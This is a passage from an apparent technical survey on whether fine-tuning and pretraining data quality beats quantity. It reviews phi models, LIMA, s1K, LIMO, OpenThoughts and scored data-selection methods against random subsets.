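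On MATH, a public set of competition problems, phi-4 scored 80.4 percent and GPT-4o, the larger model that served as its teacher, scored 74.6 percent. On PhiBench, the team's internal test, phi-4 scored 56.2 percent and GPT-4o scored 72.4 percent, even though the team had used PhiBench to guide its choices for phi-4. PhiBench's questions are original and cover a wider range of work, such as debugging programs and finding errors in proofs. Because the two tests measure different skills, the reversal does not prove that phi-4 had overfitted to MATH, but it suggests that phi-4's lead over GPT-4o was limited to certain kinds of problems.

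### Missing facts

Textbooks written by a model contain far fewer facts than the web. Phi-1 handled only Python, had trouble with less common software packages, and did much worse when a request contained grammatical mistakes.

Abdin and colleagues measured the loss of knowledge in a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on synthetic text. Compared with phi-3-medium, a model of similar size trained on both web and synthetic text, it scored 12.1 points higher on HumanEval and 4.9 higher on MATH but 14.8 lower on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. When rewritten web pages replaced half of the synthetic text, the deficit on TriviaQA shrank to 7.7 points and the lead on MATH grew to 8.1. Rewriting a page keeps some of its facts, including ones that a model generating a textbook from only a topic might omit or be unable to produce.

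In trials, mixtures with more synthetic text had slightly higher average scores, but the team kept some knowledge-heavy web pages in the final mixture because these were clearly better for TriviaQA. Phi-4 was still weak on facts. It scored 3 percent on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, compared with 39.4 percent for GPT-4o. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the team had trained phi-4 to decline questions it could not answer, which lowered its score. But they also report that it sometimes invented biographies when asked about a plausible name.

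A developer who chooses RL tasks solely for how well they teach reasoning could make the same trade without noticing. Scores on reasoning benchmarks would improve, and the developer would have to test something other than reasoning to find out what the model had missed.

### Mixtures of synthetic and natural text

The phi teams changed many things at once and kept some details of their data secret, so outsiders could not easily tell how much the synthetic text itself had helped. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled comparison in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained many language models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens of unfiltered Common Crawl text, synthetic text, or mixtures of the two.

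A 7-billion-parameter model wrote the synthetic text in three styles: web pages rewritten in clear English like Wikipedia's, web pages turned into questions and answers, and new textbook chapters on topics taken from the web. The researchers then measured held-out loss on a wide range of English text, excluding code and mathematics.

Training on rewritten pages alone was no faster than training on the original web text, and training on textbooks alone was clearly worse. With a large data budget, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. The proportions mattered more for textbooks. Mixtures with one third textbooks did better than web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but mixtures with two thirds textbooks did worse.

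Kang and colleagues suggest roughly 30 percent as a good share of rewritten text. They also found that a model larger than about 8 billion parameters does not necessarily write better training text. Among the models trained on such text, larger ones tolerated high synthetic shares less well, and on a fixed budget of 50 billion tokens, the benefit of a one-third share of textbooks seemed to shrink as models grew. These trends come from small models, and the curves for larger ones are extrapolations.

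Many developers would also gain less than the comparison with unfiltered web text suggests. Ordinary filtering saves compute too, so adding rewritten pages to already filtered data would probably reduce compute by less than a factor of five to ten.

The results seem to conflict with phi-4, where synthetic text and web rewrites made up 55 percent of the training data, but the two teams measured different things. The phi-4 team wanted high scores in reasoning, mathematics and coding, and accepted some loss of general knowledge. Kang and colleagues tested how well models predicted ordinary text, and their test material excluded the subjects in which phi-4 gained most. Neither result establishes a share of synthetic text that is best for every purpose.

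The 14 passes over phi-4's synthetic text also seem to conflict with the finding that repetition does little harm up to about four epochs but more beyond that. The other sources in the training mixture may partly explain this, because they diluted the repeats. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) finds that a scarce source can be repeated many more times when it is part of a mixture, because the generic data limit overfitting, though its experiments did not involve synthetic text. Dilution cannot be the whole explanation, since the phi-4 team also trained a model on synthetic text alone, with more than 20 passes over each source, and its benchmark scores kept rising.

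Kazdan and colleagues found that a synthetic corpus can run short of new meanings much sooner than web text, so generating more synthetic text is not always a good alternative to repeating it. Better organization might make each token more useful. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), for example, argues for organizing synthetic textbook data at the level of whole books.

### The teacher's contribution

The 7 billion tokens reported for phi-1 do not include the training data of the models that helped create its data set. Gunasekar and colleagues list GPT-3.5 at 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times phi-1's size, but do not give the amount of data it trained on. The classifier that filtered the code also relied on a pretrained CodeGen model, and the CodeGen models in their comparison had trained on 577 billion tokens, about 80 times phi-1's entire data set.

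The method can still be worthwhile. Training phi-1 did not require training GPT-3.5 again, and the same teacher can write data for any number of students. Someone training a model for a well-defined purpose may reasonably count only the cost of running the teacher. But phi-1 is not evidence that a good small corpus makes bulk data unnecessary, because its teacher was trained on bulk data.

Abdin and colleagues argue that phi-4 does more than copy its teacher, GPT-4o, because it scored higher on MATH and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. One way a student can surpass its teacher is by training on majority votes, which the team used to improve the answers to questions they had collected. If a teacher gets a question right 60 percent of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of five answers is right at least 68 percent of the time, so the student can learn from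 better answers than the teacher typically gives. The team also ran synthetic code against tests, and collected tens of millions of problems from websites and existing data sets. They found that questions written by people were substantially more effective than synthetic ones. Phi-4's lead over its teacher is therefore consistent with the objection, since the teacher's knowledge was still necessary and the team added more computing and a lot of human work.

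Correctness explains little of phi-1's success. Gunasekar and colleagues report that the material GPT-3.5 generated had a high error rate, and they were surprised by how well phi-1 did despite this. The phi-4 team was much stricter about the web pages from which they derived synthetic text, because they had found that small errors in a source could badly damage the documents based on it. They did not report measurements of this effect, so it is hard to say how much the extra care helped.

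Phi-1 most clearly shows the value of relevant, concentrated teaching material, produced using a larger model's compute. The filter raised the share of instructive code, and the exercises matched the model's intended task. For RL environments, this supports using a strong model to write many tasks that closely resemble the intended work. It gives little support to buying a few carefully audited tasks, because the largest gain came from about 880,000 machine-written exercises with many mistakes.

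## Thousand-example fine-tuning sets

Phi-1 needed many exercises, but other teams have fine-tuned much larger models on about a thousand examples and matched or beaten models fine-tuned on fifty or a hundred times as many. These results look like strong support for quality over quantity, and they come from SFT, which is closer to RL than pretraining is.

In these sets, "quality" mostly means form. A good example is an answer in the tone of a helpful assistant, or a solution that works through a hard problem in small steps, with checks along the way. The example doesn't have to be correct, and nearly half the solutions in one of the best-known sets are wrong.

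### LIMA

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta, on exactly 1,000 prompts and answers.

| Source | Examples |
|---|---|
| Stack Exchange forums on science and technology | 200 |
| Other Stack Exchange forums, such as cooking and travel | 200 |
| wikiHow articles | 200 |
| Stories from a Reddit writing forum | 150 |
| Super-Natural Instructions, an existing set of language tasks | 50 |
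| Prompts and answers that the researchers wrote | 200 |

LIMA took the top answer to highly rated Stack Exchange questions if that answer had a score of at least 10. A program then removed answers that were very short, very long or written in the first person. The researchers also wrote some answers themselves, in a uniform tone, usually acknowledging the question before answering it. The whole set came to about 750,000 tokens.

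Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43 percent of comparisons with GPT-4, 46 percent with Anthropic's Claude, 58 percent with Google's Bard and 65 percent with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. They preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57 percent of its comparisons. The comparison with Alpaca 65B is the most relevant to quality versus quantity, because Alpaca is the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 machine-generated examples. The workers preferred LIMA's answers more often than Alpaca's.

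Zhou and colleagues then varied the data, using a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and at least 2,000 examples, because training a model of that size on 1,000 was less stable. ChatGPT graded the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers raised the grade by half a point. Stack Exchange data also did better than wikiHow data, which is less varied because every prompt is a "how to" question, though the two sources differ in other ways too. Using up to 16 times as many filtered Stack Exchange examples made no difference to the grade.

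People who say that a thousand examples are enough are often thinking of that last result. But a general helpfulness grade would probably not reflect an improvement in mathematics or factual accuracy.

LIMA's 1,000 fine-tuning examples contained no conversations, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns when tested in conversation. After the researchers added 30 example dialogues and retrained the model, it failed on 1 of 46 turns.

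### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explain these results with the superficial alignment hypothesis, according to which "a model's knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and "alignment teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Alignment here means training a model to behave as an assistant. The web contains quarrels, advertisements and explanations, and a pretrained model can continue any of them. On this view, fine-tuning only teaches the model which kind of text to produce, so a few examples should be enough.

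Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) reached a similar view of pretraining from a less favorable result in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers to all kinds of questions. Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge and coding, the fine-tuned models did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse.

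The fine-tuned models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA model also used a list 13 percent of the time, while the model fine-tuned on the most data did so 81 percent of the time. GPT-4 judged 57 percent of the original model's answers authoritative in tone, and 98 percent after fine-tuning. Raters without expert knowledge can easily mistake a confident, well-organized answer for a correct one.

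The table gives accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | LLaMA, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT's answers to all kinds of questions | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 questions and answers like those in the test | 22 | 27 |

The narrow set helped, but the models could hardly have learned many of the test answers from 6,000 questions about other subjects. They may instead have learned to give the short factual replies that score well on the test.

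These results weaken the evidence from LIMA, which also relied on crowd workers' preferences. The results do not contradict LIMA's hypothesis, because Gudibande and colleagues also conclude that knowledge comes mainly from pretraining. They found that a larger base model helped far more than additional fine-tuning data.

### A thousand reasoning examples

Mathematics is a harder test of the idea because answers are judged on correctness rather than tone. In early 2025, two teams each fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about a thousand worked solutions.

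Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, selected their examples as follows:

1. Collect 59,029 questions from 16 sources, mostly mathematics, and have one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning and an answer to each.
2. For quality, remove failed requests and badly formatted items, which leaves 51,581.
3. For difficulty, remove every question that either of two Qwen2.5 models can solve, which leaves 24,496.
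4. For diversity, pick a subject area at random, then a question from that area, favoring questions with long reasoning. Repeat until there are 1,000 questions from 50 areas.

The 1,000 include 384 questions from sources that the researchers trusted enough to exempt from further filtering.

"s1: Simple test-time scaling" compares this set, s1K, with other selections from the same pool. It tests them on AIME 2024 (30 competition problems), MATH500 (500 easier ones), and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions).

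| Fine-tuning data | AIME 2024, problems solved | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| 1,000 at random | 11 | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | 8 | 91.2% | 54.6% |
| s1K | 15 | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| All 59,000 | 16 | 92.8% | 58.1% |

The evidence for careful selection comes mainly from AIME, where the model trained on s1K solved four more problems than the model trained on 1,000 random examples. On MATH500, training on the random examples raised the score by 6.6 points, compared with 9 for s1K. Training on the 1,000 longest solutions gave slightly better results than s1K on GPQA and slightly worse results on MATH500.

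Using all 59,000 examples gave about the same results as s1K, though the 95 percent confidence interval on AIME runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better. The one-problem lead that Dohmatob and colleagues reported for the smaller set seems to come from comparing different test settings. Muennighoff and colleagues reached the 56.7 percent quoted for s1K by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model would have stopped, which made it reason for longer. Without that technique, s1K scored 50.0 percent, solving one problem fewer than the full set did.

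An automatic grader judged only 53.6 percent of the solutions in s1K correct, but the researchers kept the rest because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, started with tens of millions of problems and kept 817. They removed problems that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, then kept only those that much stronger models often got wrong. For each problem they chose a solution with the right answer, detailed explanations of the difficult steps and frequent checks of the work.

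| Fine-tuning data | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.5% | 79.4% | 49.9% |
| NuminaMath sample | 100,000 | 6.5% | 59.2% | 32.3% |
| OpenThoughts-114k | 114,000 | 50.2% | 80.6% | 58.3% |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% | 94.8% | 72.8% |

NuminaMath differs from LIMO in the kind of solution as well as the number. Its solutions are mostly ordinary worked answers without the long self-checking found in LIMO's examples, so the model trained on them may have learned to think less. OpenThoughts-114k is a fairer comparison because DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 wrote its solutions. But the model trained on it scored 10 points lower on MATH500 than the s1 study's model trained on a random thousand examples, though both started from the same model. Something other than the size of the set, such as the training settings, may partly explain the lower score.

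The starting model scored 26.7 percent on AIME in the study by Muennighoff and colleagues, who gave it one attempt at each problem, and 16.5 percent in the study by Ye and colleagues, who averaged 16 attempts with some randomness. This 10-point gap comes from the testing method alone, which is a good reason to ignore small differences between the two fine-tuning sets.

Ye and colleagues also tested difficulty separately by having R1 solve 500 easy problems, 500 harder ones and 500 from past AIME competitions, then fine-tuning a model on each set. The model trained on the AIME set scored 51.5 percent on AIME 2024, about 16 points more than the one trained on the easy set. Some of that advantage may come from training on problems from the same competition as the test. Training on the easy set, with unedited solutions, still roughly doubled the starting model's score. In another test, which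 used the same 500 problems throughout, training on the best-organized solutions led to AIME scores about 15 points higher than training on the worst.

### Evidence that more examples still help

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build fine-tuning sets for reasoning, mostly using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. With each recipe they tried, scores tended to rise as the set grew from 316 to 31,600 examples. They eventually built a set of 1.2 million examples, which outperformed both LIMO and an improved version of s1K in their comparisons at the same model size.

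The table shows how successive models in the series scored on AIME 2025, a competition the researchers did not use when choosing their methods.

| Fine-tuning set | Examples | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 12.7% |
| OpenThoughts-114k | 114,000 | 25.3% |
| OpenThoughts2 | 1 million | 38.7% |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | 53.3% |

Between the last two sets, the number of examples rose by a fifth and the score rose by almost 15 points, so most of the gain must have come from better data. Guha and colleagues found that choosing difficult questions helped, as did using a better teacher, which was not the model with the highest scores. At a fixed size of 31,600 examples, drawing programming questions from the two best sources gave an average score of 41.3 percent, compared with 36.4 percent for the 16 best. This differs from LIMA's result on diversity, probably because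 LIMA had to answer requests of every kind, while these tests covered only mathematics, code and science.

Checking the answers was less useful, because none of the methods the team tried for removing wrong or poor solutions clearly beat keeping everything. The team also found that the teacher could answer each question 16 times instead of the team collecting more questions. At that rate, the 1.2 million examples contain only about 75,000 questions.

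The disagreement with s1 may come partly from model size, since a 32-billion-parameter model probably has more mathematical ability for a small set to bring out than a 7-billion-parameter one. But other 32-billion-parameter models scored higher than s1 after fine-tuning on larger sets. Muennighoff and colleagues report that their own model scored 56.7 percent on AIME 2024 with the "Wait" technique, while a model fine-tuned on 17,000 of R1's solutions scored 63.3 and one that DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 scored 72.6. They say it is an open question whether 1,000 examples could match the larger sets.

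In contrast, *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training* concludes from a mathematical model that SFT works best with a few challenging examples, and that too many can weaken what a language model learned in pretraining. The OpenThoughts results suggest that any point at which more examples become harmful is well above a thousand, at least for mathematics and code.

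### Tests on newer base models

Raghavendra and colleagues tested the superficial alignment hypothesis directly in 2024. They reasoned that if a model already has an ability, a few examples should bring its score close to the maximum, and they found that this generally does not happen. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, reply that the answer depends on the score one has in mind. They therefore measure how much information a model needs in order to reach a given score:

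C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the model θ

The program can contain training examples, a prompt or changes to the model's parameters, and its length includes everything except the original model and standard software. The researchers shorten the program by compressing the examples with the model itself, so examples that the model predicts well add very little to the length.

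They applied this to SmolLM3 and Olmo 3, two recent families of open models, using examples from collections other than LIMA, s1K or LIMO. On GSM8K, a set of grade school arithmetic problems, no pretrained model scored above 29.6 percent without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much information as 545 typed characters, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model's score to 72.2 percent. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4 percent, and much longer ones did little better.

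This supports the hypothesis for moderate scores on easy mathematics, but the results for SmolLM3 are less favorable. The researchers could get at most 58.4 percent from its pretrained version, using a program of about 6 gigabytes. They reached 82.8 percent with the version that its developers had already fine-tuned, and programs longer than about a kilobyte made little difference. The developers' fine-tuning therefore seems to have done more than select a format, although it included GSM8K's training problems. All these program lengths are upper limits, because nobody can prove that a shorter program does not exist.

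*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines superficial knowledge differently, as only what a model can gain from changes to its final layer. Such changes were enough to make a model safer and less toxic, but they left a gap in arithmetic and truthfulness. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that changing the final layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model, so the gap does not show that the model lacked the ability.

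### Eliciting an ability and teaching one

People often confuse the claim that a small fine-tuning set can elicit an ability the model already has with the claim that it can teach an ability the model lacks. LIMA, s1 and LIMO all support the first claim, and their makers explain their results that way. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also presents the s1 result as evidence that pretrained models already have the ability to reason.

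The clearest evidence comes from Ye and colleagues, who fine-tuned an older model, Qwen1.5, on the same 817 examples. Qwen1.5 has the same number of parameters as Qwen2.5 but was pretrained on weaker data, especially in mathematics and code. After fine-tuning, Qwen1.5 scored 10.0 percent on AIME 2024 and 60.4 percent on MATH500, compared with 57.1 and 94.8 percent for Qwen2.5. If the examples themselves had taught the mathematics, the older model should have gained much more from them.

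The elicitation account is hard to refute without a separate test of what the base model can do, because one can explain a small set's success or failure by assuming the base model already had or lacked the ability. One could test this by letting the base model attempt each problem many times and seeing whether it ever succeeds. Muennighoff and colleagues ran a similar test, giving the original Qwen model up to 64 attempts and taking its most common answer. Its performance still did not match the fine-tuned model's. But a rare correct answer would be outvoted, so the result does not show that the ability was absent.

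Test contamination makes the account even harder to assess. AIME 2024 took place months before Qwen2.5 was released, so the model's pretraining data may include the problems and their solutions. Fine-tuning could then help the model recall solutions as well as reason. Muennighoff and colleagues removed training questions that shared a run of eight words with a test question, but they could not filter Qwen's pretraining data. Ye and colleagues also found that LIMO made large gains on recent Chinese examinations, including a rise from 27.3 to 75.4 percent on the 2024 national league problems. Memorized answers are therefore less likely to explain the whole gain, though some contamination on AIME is still possible.

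A small set can still teach something narrow. A thousand examples could cover an airline's refund rules, for instance, because the rules would fit in the examples, but they could not cover most of organic chemistry. Gudibande and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning a model on answers it has no way of knowing may teach it to guess.

The same distinction applies to RL environments. If a model sometimes completes a type of task, a few environments may be enough to make it reliable, and some teams have reported gains from RL on very few problems. But if the model never completes that type of task, a small set of carefully audited tasks will not supply the knowledge it lacks.

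### What others had already spent

Before it was fine-tuned on LIMA's thousand examples, LLaMA had already trained on more than a trillion tokens, over a million times as many as the examples contain. For the reasoning models, the relevant figure is the amount of mathematics in the earlier training data. According to Ye and colleagues, Llama 3 used 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning alone, about twice as many as in all of Llama 2's training data.

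Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had also been through instruction tuning before either team began. Most of the solutions in the teams' datasets came from other models. Gemini produced those in s1K, and R1 was one of the models that produced LIMO's. DeepSeek had trained R1 with RL on what Muennighoff and colleagues describe as millions of samples. The small sets therefore depend partly on large-scale RL that someone else had already done, so they are poor evidence that RL itself needs only a few tasks.

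Selecting the examples also took a lot of computation. Fine-tuning on s1K took 7 hours of processor time, compared with 394 for the full pool, but the team first had to generate solutions to all 59,029 questions. It also had two models attempt the questions and a third grade the attempts. A developer who used this method for RL environments would need about 59 candidate tasks for each one kept, or more than 10,000 with LIMO's method.

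## Scored selection against random subsets in instruction tuning

LIMA and s1K relied partly on hand selection, which would take far too long for a pool of a million examples. Automatic methods score every example and keep the highest-scoring ones. If the resulting small subset does as well as the full pool, that is only weak evidence that the score is useful, because a random subset of the same size might have done as well. The random subset is therefore the right baseline, and on large pools it has proved hard to beat.

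Depending on the score, "quality" can mean the apparent accuracy of an answer, the difficulty of a request, or resemblance to a task the developer cares about.

### Scores that need no target task

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, had ChatGPT grade the accuracy of all 52,002 examples in Alpaca's training set from 0 to 5. They fine-tuned LLaMA models on the 9,229 examples graded 4.5 or higher, on the full set, and on a random subset of 9,229 examples. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the high-grade model's answers to those of both other models. Three people also compared the high-grade and full-set models on 160 prompts. They preferred the high-grade model's answer on 63 prompts and the full-set model's on 33, and rated the other 64 as ties.

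Grading the data helped much less on standard benchmarks. On three of the four, the graded subset beat the full set by less than one point. On MMLU, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 45.0 percent with the random subset, 46.1 with the graded subset and 47.9 with the full set.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, found that ChatGPT gives most examples similar grades when it sees them one at a time. Their method, DEITA, avoids this by grading several versions of an example together:

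1. Take 2,000 instructions and have ChatGPT rewrite each one five times, making it more complex each time.
2. Have ChatGPT rank and score the six versions side by side.
3. Train a 7-billion-parameter model to predict these complexity scores. Train another in the same way to predict the quality of answers, using answers that ChatGPT has made more helpful and detailed.
4. Multiply the two predicted scores for every example in the pool.
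5. Go down the list from the highest score, skipping any example whose embedding is too close to one already chosen, until the set is full.

Liu and colleagues used DEITA to select 6,000 examples from a pool of about 300,000. A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned on them scored 6.46 on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10, compared with 5.84 for 6,000 random examples. Fine-tuning on just 3,000 DEITA examples matched fine-tuning on the whole pool. Selecting examples by AlpaGasus-style grading gave 5.61, lower than the random subset, but to save money the researchers had ChatGPT grade only 50,000 examples.

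Answer length is the score that takes the least compute. The table compares it with the separate parts of DEITA and with perplexity, on the 300,000-example pool and on a noisier pool of 100,000.

| How the 6,000 examples were chosen | Cleaner pool | Noisier pool |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Longest answers | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| DEITA's quality score | 6.19 | 5.67 |
| DEITA's complexity score | 6.27 | 5.57 |
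| Highest perplexity | 4.06 | 1.89 |

In the noisier pool, selecting by length did almost as well as selecting by the trained quality score. Selecting for high perplexity did badly because it mostly picked very short answers.

### Scores based on a target task

LESS, the method that Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, propose, estimates how much an example would help with a particular task. The developer supplies a few examples of that task, such as 285 questions for MMLU or 9 for TydiQA, a test of question answering in nine languages. A candidate is useful if training on it would push the model's parameters in a direction that also lowers the loss on the target examples. The score is

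I(z, z′) = Σ η_i × cos(g_i(z′), u_i(z))

where z is the candidate, z′ is a target example, and the sum runs over several saved versions of the model. In version i, u_i(z) is the change that training on z would cause, g_i(z′) is the direction that lowers the loss on z′ fastest, and η_i is the learning rate. Suppose the target calls for a change of (1, 1) in two parameters. A candidate that pushes them by (2, 2) has a cosine of 1, one that pushes by (2, 0) has 0.71, and one that pushes by (1, −1) has 0. The cosine ignores the size of the push, which is useful because short answers tend to have larger gradients and would otherwise win too often.

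LESS first trains the model briefly on a random 5 percent of the pool, saving versions of the model during training. It then scores every candidate and keeps the top 5 percent, or about 13,500 of the 270,000 examples. Training on these often worked better than training on the whole pool.

RDS+ (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*) also needs target examples but compares the model's internal representations instead of its gradients. It runs each text through a model and averages the tokens' last-layer representations, giving later tokens more weight because their representations reflect more of the text. In a text of four tokens, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The method then cycles through the target examples, each time adding the candidate most similar to the current one.

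### Results on larger pools

Developers of widely used models fine-tune on hundreds of thousands or millions of examples, drawn from much larger pools than most of these studies used. Ivison and colleagues therefore used each method to choose 10,000 examples from a pool of 5.8 million, and another 10,000 from a 200,000-example sample of that pool. They chose a separate set for each of seven tests and averaged the scores.

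| Method | Pool of 200,000 | Pool of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random, equal numbers from each source | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 |
| LESS | 44.2 | too expensive |
| Similarity by the embedding model GTR | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| Similarity by the embedding model NV-Embed | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| Middling perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 |

Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) is the model's loss on an answer given the request, divided by its loss on the same answer alone. A high value means that the request did little to help the model predict the answer.

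Four of the seven scoring methods did worse when they had more examples to choose from, probably because selection became stricter. The 10,000 examples selected were the top 5 percent of the smaller pool but the top 0.17 percent of the larger one. Stricter selection magnifies any bias in the score, as with strict web filters. A developer who selects RL tasks using a biased rating might likewise do worse with a larger catalogue.

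*Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) selected 10,000 examples from OpenHermes, which has about a million, and another 10,000 from the 440,000 English conversations in WildChat. It used only methods that don't need a stronger model as a grader, which excluded AlpaGasus and DEITA. The table gives average scores across the paper's tests, with five random draws for comparison.

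| Training set | Llama 3 8B, OpenHermes | Llama 3 8B, WildChat | Qwen2 7B, OpenHermes | Qwen2 7B, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, lowest draw | 51.6 | 52.8 | 57.0 | 58.5 |
| Random, average | 53.0 | 53.4 | 58.1 | 59.2 |
| Random, highest draw | 54.0 | 54.4 | 59.3 | 59.6 |
| LESS | 50.8 | 53.5 | 55.5 | 53.8 |
| IFD | 48.7 | 53.1 | 55.1 | 57.4 |
| SelectIT (the model's own ratings) | 51.8 | 51.2 | 58.0 | 58.7 |
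| Cross-entropy (total loss on the answer) | 47.6 | 54.1 | 54.0 | 60.4 |
| DiverseEvol (examples far from those already chosen) | 53.5 | 52.1 | 59.6 | 59.7 |
| ZIP (examples that compress poorly together) | 52.9 | 54.6 | 58.8 | 60.5 |
| Longest examples in each cluster | 56.2 | 55.5 | 58.2 | 58.6 |
| The whole collection | 57.2 | 54.6 | 59.7 | 61.7 |

No method beat the random average by more than a point in all four cases. The same was true with subsets of 50,000 examples. At that size, DiverseEvol beat the best random draw by 1.6 points for Qwen2 on OpenHermes but scored below the worst draw for Llama 3 on WildChat.

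However, the test was unfair to LESS. Xia, Yu and colleagues wanted a generally capable model and had no single target task, so they gave LESS 1,000 random examples from the collection as its target. They also simplified DiverseEvol so that it would fit in memory.

### Variety and the cleanliness of the pool

The examples that score highest on a single measure often resemble each other, while a random subset keeps roughly the same mix as the pool. Xia, Yu and colleagues tested whether this explained their results by dividing OpenHermes into clusters and taking the highest-scoring examples from each. When they used cross-entropy as the measure, this raised the average benchmark score by 4.9 points on Llama 3 and 3.2 on Qwen2. They conclude that diversity matters more than quality in fine-tuning data.

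Even with clustering, LESS, IFD, SelectIT and cross-entropy all stayed below the random average on both models. Clustering recovered some of the performance lost by selecting on scores, but there is no sign that the scores themselves helped.

A random subset has roughly the same mix of sources as its pool, and about 71 percent of the 5.8 million examples in this pool came from one source, Open Orca. When Ivison and colleagues chose 326,000 examples to serve all seven tests at once, models trained on a plain random subset averaged 44.5, and those trained on a subset with equal numbers from each source averaged 47.5. Balancing by source takes little extra work, so scored selection should have to beat a balanced random subset as well as a plain one.

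Scored selection also helps more when the pool contains many bad examples. DEITA's quality score beat random selection by 0.74 points in the noisier pool and 0.35 in the cleaner one. The Alpaca set, where AlpaGasus did well, contains many wrong or irrelevant answers. But bad examples in the pool don't guarantee that a score will help. The 5.8 million examples were also of mixed quality, and most methods did worse than random sampling on them.

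### The value of knowing the target

RDS+ did well partly because it used examples of the tests. Ivison and colleagues compared it with the official training mixtures for Tülu 2 and Tülu 3, two assistant models whose developers published their data. In each case, they used RDS+ to choose as many examples as the official mixture contains from all the data in that mixture's original sources.

| Training set | Tülu 2 pool, 326,000 chosen | Tülu 3 pool, 939,000 chosen |
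|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.5 | 74.6 |
| Random, balanced by source | 47.5 | 74.7 |
| Official mixture | 49.5 | 73.3 |
| RDS+, targeting the seven tests | 50.9 | 76.1 |
| RDS+, targeting Arena Hard | 50.4 | 67.3 |

On the Tülu 2 pool, selecting data to match Arena Hard, a separate collection of difficult user requests, worked nearly as well as selecting data to match the tests themselves. On the Tülu 3 pool, targeting Arena Hard gave the best score of all on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, but TydiQA fell to 49.4, compared with 72.1 when RDS+ targeted the tests. The average was 7 points below that of random selection. As with BETR's web filters, selecting for one target hurt the model on others.

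For the same reason, the lead over the official Tülu 3 mixture doesn't show that its makers chose badly. Even the random subsets beat that mixture on the seven tests, but about 12 percent of it trains the model to handle harmful or unsuitable requests, a skill none of the tests measures.

Selecting data with target examples does not always beat random sampling. NV-Embed used the same target examples as RDS+ but averaged 45.3 on the Tülu 2 pool, below balanced random sampling. Still, a developer who knows what work a model will do can rank RL tasks by their relevance to that work, and the Tülu results support this more than ranking by a general quality score.

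### Rankings that change with the test

In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) compared AlpaGasus, DEITA, Cherry (a method based on IFD) and selecting the longest answers with random subsets, in more than 60 combinations of method, pool and subset size. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on up to 10,000 examples from pools of 15,000 to 196,000.

The best method varied, even between subsets of the same dataset. On Dolly, a set of 15,000 examples written by Databricks employees, Cherry did best with 5,000 examples and worst with 10,000. As with web filters, a small trial can therefore mislead about which method will work best at a larger size. Only DEITA consistently beat random subsets on AlpacaEval, and its lead was smaller at 10,000 examples than at 5,000.

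Changing the benchmark also changed the ranking. Random subsets came last on MMLU but were competitive on a wider group of tests that included it. Results on AlpacaEval, where a model judges the answers, had little relation to results on IFEval, where a program checks whether an answer follows explicit instructions. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can recognize which answer follows an instruction, training on the full pool always did best.

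The methods did find useful examples, however. Diddee and Ippolito also drew random subsets from the examples that none of the methods had chosen, and these subsets did worse than everything else in most comparisons. An ordinary random subset includes some of the valuable examples by chance, and that seems to be enough to make it competitive.

### The cost of choosing

Scoring a pool can cost more than training on it. Diddee and Ippolito estimated the costs in dollars, excluding the cost of training on the chosen subset.

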